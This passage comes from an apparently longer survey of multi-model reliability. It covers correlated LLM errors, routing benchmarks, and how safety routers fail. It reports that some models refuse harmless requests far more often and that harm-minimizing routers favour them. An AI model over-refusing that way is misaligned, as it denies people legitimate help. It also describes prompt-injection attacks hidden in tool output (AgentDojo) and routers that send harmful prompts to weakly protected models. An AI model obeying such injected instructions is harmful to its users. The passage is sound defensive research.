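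Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Covariance can be negative, so different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If method A has trouble with one tenth of the inputs and method B with a different tenth, they never fail together. If half of their difficult inputs overlap, they fail together 1.25% of the time.

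Debugging can reduce this advantage. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. For example, if both teams use the same tests, the faults left in both programs will be ones those tests miss.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested directly whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote their own version of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They did not discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27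 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if programs with these failure rates failed independently. Two inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

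In one extreme pair from the published counts, an Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs on which a Virginia program failed. If their failures were independent, we would expect less than one shared failure. A selector choosing between the two programs could never do better than the Virginia program alone.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Several programmers, for instance, checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. If the points are on a line, the angle is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these.

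Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of writing multiple versions, and several of his former students blamed the result on casual development and weak testing. In one of their own projects, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed from six programs before acceptance. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input, and that the project had published no test of independence. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs developed by a method close to the one their critics recommended. It reached the same conclusion as theirs, and one of the critics had taken part in it. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, later still described the matter as debatable. (Lyu had been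 one of the critics.)

The dispute was over whether versions fail independently, but multiple versions can be useful even if they don't. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three versions that decided by majority failed about 0.004% of the time, roughly a seventeenth as often as a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. The experiment covered only versions of one small program, and Knight and Leveson say they do not know whether the result extends to other programs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

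Cost used to discourage engineers from writing several versions of a program. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the method again. The method's value now depends partly on whether the models make the same mistakes as each other.

### Models from different companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both miss a multiple-choice question. For 349 models on one leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% if they picked wrong answers at random. For 71 models on another, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Coming from the same company added only 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. A Google model and a model from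 the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Matching wrong answers are a problem for a system that treats agreement as confirmation. A selector fails whenever both models are wrong, even if their answers differ. For a selector, the correlation between the models' errors, with each answer scored only as right or wrong, is therefore more relevant than how often their wrong answers match.

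Three studies from 2026 compare this correlation for related and unrelated models. Chen tested 15 models from nine companies on sets of questions with known answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked six leading models to judge which of two replies was better. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 downloadable (open-weight) models assess whether claims were true. The figures below for that study come from simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity.

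| Study | Measure | Same company or model family | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | Error correlation | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | False claims that both accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Choosing models from different companies or families therefore helps a little at best. In the data of Gorbett and colleagues, the correlation fell by more than a quarter, but the rate of joint errors barely changed. With a second type of classifier, joint errors were slightly more common across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The reason is that joint errors also depend on the models' individual error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. If $\rho$ is the correlation, then

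$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 9.8% of the time. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate model whose correlation with the other is 0.26 would lower this to 8.2%, but if the replacement is wrong 25% of the time, the figure is 9.5%. Individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a designer would learn much more from testing a pair than from knowing who made the models.

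### Stronger models

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It compares the observed rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance:

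$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they agree 91% of the time, halfway between 82% and 100%, the score is 0.5. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. The score rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. They tested only multiple-choice questions, though people mostly use these models for free text.

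Newer models also tend to fail on the same cases. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91% to 93% of one set of replies correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models. The three newer models made the same errors 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent.

One small study points the other way. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated from what each of 62 tasks required. The scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. These correlations measure whether models do badly on the same tasks, not whether they make the same errors, though the two are related.

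Strong models can have more correlated errors than weak ones and still fail together less often. Using Hossain and colleagues' averages, the formula estimates that two of the strong judges would both be wrong in about 5% of cases, compared with 16% for two of the open-weight judges. But a second strong judge would miss about 60% of the first one's errors, compared with about 47% for a second open-weight judge.

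### When every model fails

Pairwise figures are not enough for portfolios of three or more models because, as Chen proves, no calculation from pairwise correlations can recover the rate at which every model fails. Suppose three models each fail on half of the cases and any two fail together on a quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero. All three might fail together on a quarter of the cases, with exactly one failing on each of the rest. A perfect selector would then succeed on 75% of cases. Alternatively, exactly two might fail on three quarters of the cases and none on the rest, in which case a perfect selector would succeed on all of them.

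Chen therefore directly counted the problems that every model got wrong. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 5.2%. The best single model was wrong on 16.4%, so about a third of its errors were on problems where a selector had no correct answer to choose. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same 7.9%.

The format of the questions strongly affected how often all the models failed together. At least one of the 52 models was right on each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, but when Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. Guessing probably explains much of this, since with dozens of models and four options, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a portfolio look safer than it would be when its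 members write their own answers.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Kohli estimates that the nine votes contained about as much information as two independent votes.

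Some of these shared failures may come from mistakes in the answer key, which make every model look wrong at once. This matters more as models improve. If three judges score 92% and 2% of the labels are wrong, their errors would appear correlated at about 0.23 even if their real mistakes were independent. Label mistakes at that rate could explain part, but not all, of the 0.56 correlation that Hossain and colleagues found.

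### What this means for choosing a portfolio

A fallback is useful when the usual method fails and the fallback does not, so designers should measure directly how often that happens. A low correlation can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between strong judges and open-weight ones, compared with 0.42 between strong judges from different companies. In their test, a strong judge was wrong in about 11 of every 100 cases. Based on their averages, a second strong judge would be right in about 5.7 of those 11 cases, and an open-weight judge in about 6.2.

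Switching to the weaker judge could therefore correct slightly more errors than switching to the second strong judge, but it could also introduce far more. The weaker judge would be wrong in about 29% of all cases where the strong judge was right, compared with 5.7% for the second strong judge. It is the better fallback only if the selector rarely switches by mistake.

These figures all measure accuracy, which is different from safety. A wrong answer to an algebra problem may harm nobody. When the danger is misuse, two models fail together if both give a correct and dangerous answer, such as instructions for making a poison, but an accuracy test would count this as a success for both.

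Measured correlations can also change when the subject is safety. On 300 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, which people labeled for helpfulness and harm, the correlation between the GPT, Claude and Grok judges was 0.60, about the same as before. Among three Gemini models it fell from about 0.4 to 0.32. The six strong judges were right only 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the open-weight judges. But this test measures how models judge replies, and a model that recognizes a harmful reply may still write one. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models and found that which harmful requests a model complied with depended much more on its particular training run than on its training data.

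How often two programs fail together also depends on the mix of requests, because Eckhardt and Lee's formula averages over the inputs that occur in use. In their model, two programs that have trouble with the same tenth of inputs fail together 2.5% of the time in ordinary use. If a hostile user sends only those inputs, they fail together 25% of the time.

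## Benchmark studies of routing between language models

A router has to choose a language model before it sees any answers, so it usually achieves only part of the improvement possible from using the best model for each case instead of the single best model overall. Benchmarks measure how large that part is. Most count correct answers, and few measure harm.

### How a routing benchmark works

A routing benchmark starts with a grid with a row for each request and a column for each model. Each cell records how well that model handled that request. Filling the grid is expensive because every model has to answer every request, but researchers can then test any router by looking up the cells it picks. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) provides an early grid with more than 405,000 results. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides one of similar size, built from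 33 newer models and 21 datasets.

A typical router converts the text of a request into numbers that represent its meaning and learns which models did well on similar requests. Li and colleagues train each router on 70% of the requests, test it on the other 30%, and repeat this with five random splits. They compare each router's accuracy with the accuracy of always using the single best model and of using the best model for each request.

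They ran one test with 20 small models on 15 datasets and another with 13 larger models, including GPT-5, on ten.

| Choice of model | Accuracy, small models | Accuracy, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Single best | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Best router tested | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Per-case best | 91.6% | 85.7% |

The best routers closed 17% of the gap between the single best model and the best model for each case when choosing among small models, and 13% when choosing among larger ones. Leading selectors close 25% to 96% of the equivalent gap on hard search problems. Several routers did worse than the single best model. The commercial router OpenRouter averaged 49.7% on the nine datasets for which it has a score, while GPT-5, one of the models it could choose, averaged 65.6% on the same datasets. The most economical router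 matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost.

With the larger models, the best router's gain came entirely from three datasets, which cover software repair, short factual questions and open-ended instructions. On software repair, it scored 35.2%, compared with 16.7% for GPT-5. On the other seven datasets, it did slightly worse than GPT-5.

In both tests, using the best model for each dataset would have beaten every router, though this baseline benefits from hindsight because the researchers chose the models by their test scores. Li and colleagues suggest that routers mostly learn to tell apart broad subjects such as mathematics and programming. The routers did badly when the right choice depended on the particular question. On 410 test questions that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly, two of the leading routers picked a correct model about a quarter of the time.

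### What a router can know in advance

The per-case best depends on information that no router has. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separate what a router could achieve from what only hindsight could. Let $R_m$ be 1 if model $m$ answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $Z$ be whatever the router sees before it chooses, usually the text of the request. Then

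$$\max_m E[R_m] \;\le\; E\Big[\max_m E[R_m \mid Z]\Big] \;\le\; E\Big[\max_m R_m\Big]$$

The left side is the accuracy of the single best model, the middle is the accuracy of the best possible router that sees only $Z$, and the right side is the accuracy of choosing the best model for each case. If two models each answer half of the questions correctly, purely by chance and independently, the three values are 50%, 50% and 75%, and no router can recover any of the 25-point gap.

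The researchers tested eight small models from six families on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Single best | Per-case best | Gap in points | Best router's gain in points | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 300 | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 | 1.4 | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 300 | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 | 2.6 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 200 | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
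| MMLU (academic subjects) | 300 | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 | 2.3 | 7.6% |

The gains are three to eight questions per benchmark. Shihab and colleagues calculated confidence intervals that account for choosing the best model and the best router from the same results. On all four benchmarks, the intervals for the gap exclude zero, but those for the routers' gain include it. The data therefore show that the models complement each other, but not that any tested router can exploit this.

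Part of the reported gap between routers and the best choice of model for each request may be noise, since most benchmark grids record each model's answer to a request only once. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) cites an estimate by T.-R. Chen that such chance variation accounts for 12% to 36% of the gap.

### How much of the gap is task type

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, examined which questions make up the gap. The study tested 14 models that were current in August 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 294 questions covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. The best single model answered 249 questions correctly, and 280 were answered correctly by at least one model, which leaves a gap of 31 questions.

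Lee then assigned one model to each type of task. The assigned models answered 268 questions correctly, which accounted for 19 of the 31. Nine of the other 12 were programming questions. Choosing the model by language as well recovered only three more.

Rerunning the whole grid with identical settings changed 5.4% of the scores. When Lee counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times, the gap was 29 questions, and the table recovered 21 of them. Also choosing by language left only six questions for a more sophisticated router to recover.

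However, Lee used the same questions to choose the table and to score it, so some of its gain is probably luck. Each type of task has only 42 questions. If 14 equally good models each had an independent 85% chance of answering any question correctly, choosing the best model for each type in this way would appear to gain about 15 questions over the single best model. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces this effect, but luck could still account for much of the 19-question gain.

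Li and colleagues provide some independent support, because they tested routers on new questions from familiar datasets. The best routers scored within about a point of using the best model for each dataset. Choosing a model by task type therefore seems to achieve most of what current routers can, at least while the types of task stay the same.

It was also uncertain which single model was best. Lee compared ten reasonable ways of scoring the answers, including separate scores for each language, and five models each came first under at least one.

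### Choosing the single best in hindsight

A router's reported gain depends on the model it is compared with. Li and colleagues compare routers with the single best model, which they choose using results that include the test questions. The router does not have the results for those questions, and a company choosing a model for future use would not have such results either.

Suppose ten models each have a true harm rate of 20%, and researchers test them on 100 requests. If the models fail independently, the lowest measured rate will be about 14% on average. A router would have a harm rate of 20% whichever models it chose, so it would appear about six points worse than the model with the lowest measured rate. A company that adopted that model would also have a harm rate of 20%.

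Bhatti and Vaddina split this advantage of hindsight into two parts. Let $h_j$ be the true harm rate of model $j$ on the kind of requests in the test, and $\hat h_j$ its rate on the actual test requests. If $\hat\jmath$ is the model that did best on the training requests, the expected advantage is

$$\Big(E[h_{\hat\jmath}] - \min_j h_j\Big) + \Big(\min_j h_j - E\big[\min_j \hat h_j\big]\Big)$$

The first bracket is the extra harm from choosing the wrong model in advance. The second is how much luck helps the model that scores best on the test. With $k$ models and $n$ independent test requests, this effect is at most $\sqrt{\log k/(2n)}$, so a larger test reduces it. More training data may not reduce the first bracket, because a company can still choose the wrong model if the training requests differ in kind from the test requests.

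Bhatti and Vaddina reanalyzed 20 models from LLMRouterBench's published grid and found that choosing the single best model in hindsight gave that model no advantage, even when they held out whole datasets. The best small model leads the next by 2.7 points, so reasonable samples all yield the same choice.

### A benchmark that measures harm

The choice of comparison matters much more for harm. Bhatti and Vaddina used published results from HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests, in which 44 models had responded to the same 393 harmful requests. Two language models had judged the responses, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted a response as harmful if either judge did.

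For each model, the researchers fitted a simple statistical predictor that uses the words in a request to estimate the probability of a harmful response. The router sends each request to the model with the lowest estimate. The requests fall into seven categories, which the researchers divided among five groups. They trained the router on four groups and tested it on the fifth, so it always faced categories it had not seen. This imitates distribution shift, which a safety router must withstand to handle new kinds of misuse.

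The table gives harm rates for portfolios of different sizes. The first three rows are averages over 200 random portfolios.

| Models in the portfolio | Single best chosen from the test results | Single best chosen from the training results | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1873 | 0.2299 | 0.2228 |
| 3 | 0.1278 | 0.1951 | 0.1813 |
| 5 | 0.0654 | 0.1622 | 0.1386 |
| 44 | 0.0000 | 0.1127 | 0.0819 |

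The router lowers the harm rate by 0.0071 (3%) with two models and by 0.0308 (27%) with 44, compared with a single model chosen fairly, from the training results. It looks harmful at every pool size when compared with a single model chosen in hindsight.

The zero for the "single best" model in the table is misleading because it may combine results from several models. In each of the five groups, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful response, and the model chosen in hindsight may differ between groups. No router could beat that zero. The safest model over all 393 requests had a harm rate of 0.0331.

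The figure of 0.0308 is also fragile. It comes from a single portfolio of 44 models, and in three of the five groups the router used the same model as the fair comparison, so the entire improvement comes from the other two. The figure also depends on who judges the responses. When the researchers repeated the analysis with each judge's labels separately, the router's advantage with 44 models was 0.010 under one judge and zero under the other. With two models, it was 0.009 and 0.006, close to the original 0.0071.

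### A better fixed choice

Most of this improvement does not come from switching. Bhatti and Vaddina let the training data decide how much the router should rely on the individual request. If $p_i(x)$ is the predicted harm of model $i$ on request $x$ and $\bar p_i$ is its average over all requests, the router picks the model with the lowest

$$s_i(x) = \lambda\, p_i(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\bar p_i$$

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the router relies on the request, from entirely at $\lambda = 1$ to not at all at $\lambda = 0$, where it always picks the same model. When whole categories were held out, tuning almost always set $\lambda$ to 0, and the router used more than one model in only 0.5% of the two-model portfolios and in none of the larger ones.

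Like the fair comparison, the router therefore mostly uses one model for all requests. The fair comparison chooses the model with the lowest observed harm on the training requests, and the router mostly chooses the one with the lowest average predicted harm. Choosing a fixed model by predicted harm accounts for 98.2% of the router's gain with two models and all of it in the larger portfolios. The two methods typically choose the same model, and the median difference between them is zero.

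With all 44 models, forcing the router to rely on the individual request ($\lambda = 1$) produced a harm rate of 0.0840, slightly higher than the tuned router's 0.0819.

### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

The same router performed much better when Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that every category could appear in both training and testing. It beat even the single best model chosen in hindsight, by 0.0154 to 0.0357 depending on portfolio size, and switched between models in at least 59% of portfolios. Switching can therefore reduce harm when new requests resemble old ones.

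The quality of the predictions explains the difference. Given one request to which a model responded harmfully and one to which it did not, the predictor gave the harmful case the higher estimate 86% of the time with a random split, but only 65% of the time with unfamiliar categories. Guessing would achieve 50%. Replacing the word counts with an eight-billion-parameter language model raised the 65% only to 69%. The router apparently learned which models were weak in which categories, which was of little use in a new category.

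The size of the effect varies between tests. With two models, hindsight gave the single best model an advantage of 0.0454 when whole categories were held out and 0.0026 with a random split. In six other collections of safety tests, the advantage never exceeded 0.008 with categories or other groups held out, and in two of them it was slightly larger with the random split. Even in the main test, removing 100 requests about copyright reduces the difference between the two ways of splitting from 0.041 to 0.011.

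Real services receive both familiar and unfamiliar requests, so neither split gives the harm rate to expect in use. A service with a stable mix of requests should do better than the held-out results suggest. Results on the random split poorly predict how a router will handle a new form of misuse.

Bhatti and Vaddina also found that switching worked worst on the requests that most models handled badly. With portfolios of three models, they compared the router with a fairly chosen single model on the requests where the two disagreed. The router's choice raised the harm rate by 0.7 points on requests to which fewer than 15% of the models responded harmfully, and by 33 points on requests to which 50% to 70% did. Some of the difference between these groups is built in, because the researchers sorted the requests by the same labels they used to measure harm. But the pattern persisted when they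 divided the increase by each group's average harm rate. In the harm identity, $\bar\Delta$ was therefore highest on the requests where a negative value matters most for safety.

### Committing before a task starts

An agent can encounter a danger after the router has chosen a model. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, an attacker hides instructions in the data that a tool returns, and the attack succeeds if the agent follows them. A router that sees only the user's request must choose a model before these instructions appear.

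Bhatti and Vaddina used recorded runs to calculate how well a perfect router of this kind could do. They compared five configurations, each a model with or without an added defense, on 949 scenarios. A fairly chosen single configuration had a harm rate of 0.0232, while choosing the best configuration for each scenario gave a rate of 0.0053. A router that chooses in advance could therefore reduce the harm rate by at most about 1.8 percentage points. On other sets of runs, including one with 28 configurations, choosing the best configuration for each scenario was at most 1.05 points safer than using the best fixed one.

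These limits are low mainly because the safest configurations rarely followed the hidden instructions. A gain of 1.8 points would still prevent about three quarters of the remaining harm. The tests do not measure what a router could achieve if every model had serious but different weaknesses.

The real router achieved none of this gain. Its harm predictor ranked a harmful run above a harmless one 88% of the time, but the tuning chose $\lambda = 0$ in all five rounds, and the router did no better than the fairly chosen configuration. All of these runs come from a single family of attacks.

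A router could instead switch models after the agent has read the suspicious data. Recorded runs cannot show how well this would work, because the new model may act differently from there. Bhatti and Vaddina cite an experiment by Gonuguntla in which coding agents changed models partway through a task. After an early change, the next action differed 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 6% to 35% when the model stayed the same. Testing such a router requires new runs for each possible switch, which takes much more computation than looking up results in a grid.

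### Harm rates and refusals

A model can achieve a low harm rate by refusing a large share of all requests. Of the 44 models in the HELM Safety data, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, and it ranked 37th in order from fewest such refusals to most. A router that minimizes only harm will tend to choose models like this, and its harm rate will not show how often they refuse legitimate questions.

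Refusals also make the per-case best look better than it is. With all 44 models, its harm rate is zero, because for every request at least one model gave a harmless response. For almost any request, a large enough portfolio will include a model that refuses it. Refusing every request would also give a harm rate of zero, so the gap between the per-case best and a real router's harm rate is a poor estimate of what better routing could achieve.

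### From accuracy to harm

Some findings about accuracy also apply to harm. In both cases, routers work mainly by recognizing broad categories, and they close a small share of the gap between the fairly chosen single model and the best model for each case. With two models, Bhatti and Vaddina's safety router closed roughly a tenth of this gap. That is within the range Shihab and colleagues found for accuracy, although its gain came almost entirely from choosing a better fixed model.

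The success of Lee's lookup table is less likely to carry over to safety, because a company can test models on each type of task its customers bring but not on kinds of misuse that nobody has tried yet. In LLMRouterBench, holding out whole datasets did not change which model was best, but in HELM Safety, the model that did best on the training categories was often not the best on the held-out ones.

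Harm is also harder to score than accuracy. Most of the accuracy benchmarks have answer keys, but the two judges in HELM Safety agreed on only 82.8% of responses and disagreed about which model was safest. A difference of 0.0071 between a router and a single model is small compared with that disagreement. Researchers can therefore use accuracy benchmarks to choose which routing methods to test for safety, but not to establish that those methods reduce harm.

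### Rare disasters, long tasks and changing users

Even a benchmark that measures harm directly estimates only an average over a fixed set of requests. In Bhatti and Vaddina's test, every harmful response counts the same, whether it infringes a copyright or endangers lives. A router could lower this average while making the most serious harms more frequent.

A harm that occurs only once in 10,000 requests would probably not appear in the set of 393.

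Routing benchmarks include some longer tasks, such as software repair in LLMRouterBench, but they score a single choice of model for each task. An agent that works for hours may need to choose a model many times, and an early mistake can change every later choice. Li and colleagues also list tasks with very long texts among the areas their benchmark leaves out.

Finally, the requests in a grid are fixed, whereas real users reword their requests after refusals. A router that reduces harm on the recorded requests may lose that advantage once users adapt to it, even if no one deliberately tries to steer its choices.

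## Experiments on how selectors fail

Two routers with the same average score can do very different amounts of harm, because they make mistakes on different requests. Several experiments have examined routers' mistakes directly, and some have tested ways to prevent them.

### Routing by topic instead of danger

Most routers are designed to save money. They use a more expensive model only when the estimated improvement in the answer justifies the price. They do not account for danger, so if the cheaper model is also less protected, a router can send it most of the harmful requests while doing what its designers trained it to do.

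Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, found this pattern in several routers. They tested three open-source routers that other researchers had trained on 80,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and 120,000 synthetic examples. These routers chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a much smaller model with weaker safeguards. The study also covered two commercial routers from Amazon, one for Meta's models and one for Anthropic's. The table gives the share of requests each router sent to the stronger of its two models.

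| Router | Simple programming tasks | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 100% | 4% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 8% |
| Language-model classifier | 92% | 48% |
| Random choice | 57% | 50% |
| Amazon, Meta models | 32% | 69.3% |
| Amazon, Anthropic models | 30% | 10% |

Mistral-7B complied with every harmful prompt, while GPT-4o complied with none of the undisguised prompts and 60% of those the researchers disguised with persuasive arguments. On undisguised prompts, the matrix-factorization router would therefore produce a harmful answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 0% for always using GPT-4o. The test used only 50 harmful requests and models that are now old. Kassem and colleagues give no compliance rates for the models behind Amazon's routers, so the 10% in the last row may overstate the harm.

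A router probably treats a short dangerous request as easy because it contains no code or calculation and a weak model can answer it fluently. Such a request resembles an ordinary writing task, and the matrix-factorization router sent only 20% of ordinary writing tasks to GPT-4o. The training data may add to the problem, because people who compare a refusal with a full answer may prefer the full answer, which would train a router to favor the less protected model. Kassem and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that 45 of the 48 harmful prompts sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in the training data.

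In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. In five of the settings, the routers tended to send questions with shorter answers to more expensive models. In every setting, the choice of model was at most weakly related to the question's difficulty. None of the routers was more accurate than choosing at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 at the same total cost.

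Wang and colleagues trace this behavior to the way developers score routers. Suppose a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $d$ correctly with probability $\sigma(\theta - d)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The benefit of using a strong model instead of a weak one is then

$$\sigma(\theta_{\text{strong}} - d) - \sigma(\theta_{\text{weak}} - d)$$

If the abilities are 2 and 0, the benefit of using the strong model is 46 percentage points at a difficulty of 1 but only 4 points at a difficulty of 5, where both models usually fail. A router trained to maximize accuracy for its cost therefore gains little by sending the hardest questions to the strong model. It also does well by using that model where answers are short and therefore cheap. In one test, sending the 20% of questions with the shortest answers to an expensive model gave an accuracy of 59.5%, only 1.6 points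 lower than sending the hardest 20%, at 1.5% of the cost.

The proposed remedy charges each answer at its model's average price and rewards a router for sending hard questions to the strong model. A two-model router built this way followed difficulty more closely but was no more accurate than random choice at the same cost. On unfamiliar datasets, it was mostly no better than chance at sending hard questions to the strong model. Even a perfect estimate of difficulty would not help with the harmful prompts, because dangerous questions can be easy to answer.

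A safety selector needs to estimate danger instead. The harm predictor that Bhatti and Vaddina tested does this, but distribution shift removed most of its advantage. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes SafeRoute, in which a small safety model screens ordinary requests and a larger one screens those that are hard to judge. This reduces the computation needed for screening, but the selector still has to identify which requests the small model would misjudge.

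### Replacing a correct answer

A selector can also do harm by abandoning a default that was working. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026) studied this with medical exam questions. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered each question directly. It could also use a retrieved passage, review a supplied chain of reasoning, or reconcile the passage with its own knowledge. A fifth option was to have a different model check the direct answer. In four of the seven test settings, the researchers planted subtle errors in the passage or the reasoning.

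Always using the supplied passage lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 54.7% on one set of questions with corrupted passages. Never using it also lowered accuracy on PubMedQA, whose questions come with genuine research abstracts. Answers there were right 69.7% of the time with the abstract and 48.1% without it.

The selector keeps the direct answer unless it has good evidence for another option. It estimates the probability $\hat\mu_a$ that option $a$ is correct by averaging 30 predictors trained on resampled data, and uses the spread of their estimates, $\hat\sigma_a$, as a measure of uncertainty. Each option's score is its estimated gain over the direct answer, minus a penalty for uncertainty:

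$$s_a = (\hat\mu_a - \hat\mu_0) - 0.25\,\hat\sigma_a$$

The subscript 0 denotes the direct answer. The option with the highest score replaces it only if it meets three conditions:

- Its score is at least 0.02 above the direct answer's.
- Its uncertainty is at most 0.30.
- Its score is at least −0.05.

Suppose the selector gives the direct answer an 80% chance of being right, with an uncertainty of 0.04, and gives the checking model's answer an 85% chance. The direct answer scores −0.01. If the uncertainty about the checking model's answer is 0.08, that answer scores 0.03 and replaces the direct answer. If the uncertainty is 0.20, it scores 0 and the direct answer stays, even though the estimated gain is still five percentage points. The score floor has almost no effect, because the first condition is stricter unless the uncertainty about the direct answer exceeds 0.28.

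The one exception to the rule is when a separate model judges the passage trustworthy. The selector then skips all three conditions and chooses between the passage and the reasoning. This happened on 99.2% of the PubMedQA questions.

The selector averaged 78.9% across the seven settings and scored 69.2% in its worst. The direct answer averaged 75.0% and fell to 48.1% in its worst setting. The strongest competing method averaged 78.0% but fell to 54.6%. Choosing the best of the five options for every question would have averaged 90.9%, so the selector closed about a quarter of the gap between the direct answer and that score.

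Zhang and colleagues' counts show that the selector replaced between 4.0% and 12.9% of correct direct answers with wrong ones in the four corrupted settings. This contradicts their description of the rule as preventing harmful replacements by construction.

| Setting | Correct answers made wrong | Wrong answers made right | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted passages | 32 | 48 | 4.0% |
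| Corrupted reasoning | 28 | 31 | 5.7% |
| Corrupted passages, harder questions | 8 | 4 | 12.9% |
| Corrupted reasoning, harder questions | 7 | 10 | 10.6% |

Across these 1,665 questions, the selector changed 93 answers from wrong to right and 75 from right to wrong, a net gain of about one percentage point. On the harder questions with corrupted passages, it did worse than never switching. About 84% of its average improvement over the direct answer came from PubMedQA, where the passages were genuine and the selector usually skipped the safety conditions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a selector can recognize useful information than that a margin prevents harm.

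The training procedure partly explains the remaining errors. It chose the setting of the rule with the highest average accuracy among those that avoided harmful replacements in at least 70% of the relevant practice cases. That limit is loose, and a stricter one would presumably prevent more harmful replacements but also reject more useful information.

The selector also depends heavily on the model that judges the passages. That model's judgments were about 93% accurate on the practice data, and removing them lowered the selector's worst-case accuracy from 68.2% to 56.0%. A new kind of corruption could cause that model to misjudge passages. The method also needs 5.8 model calls per question instead of one, because it produces every candidate answer before choosing.

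### Using the fallback too rarely or too often

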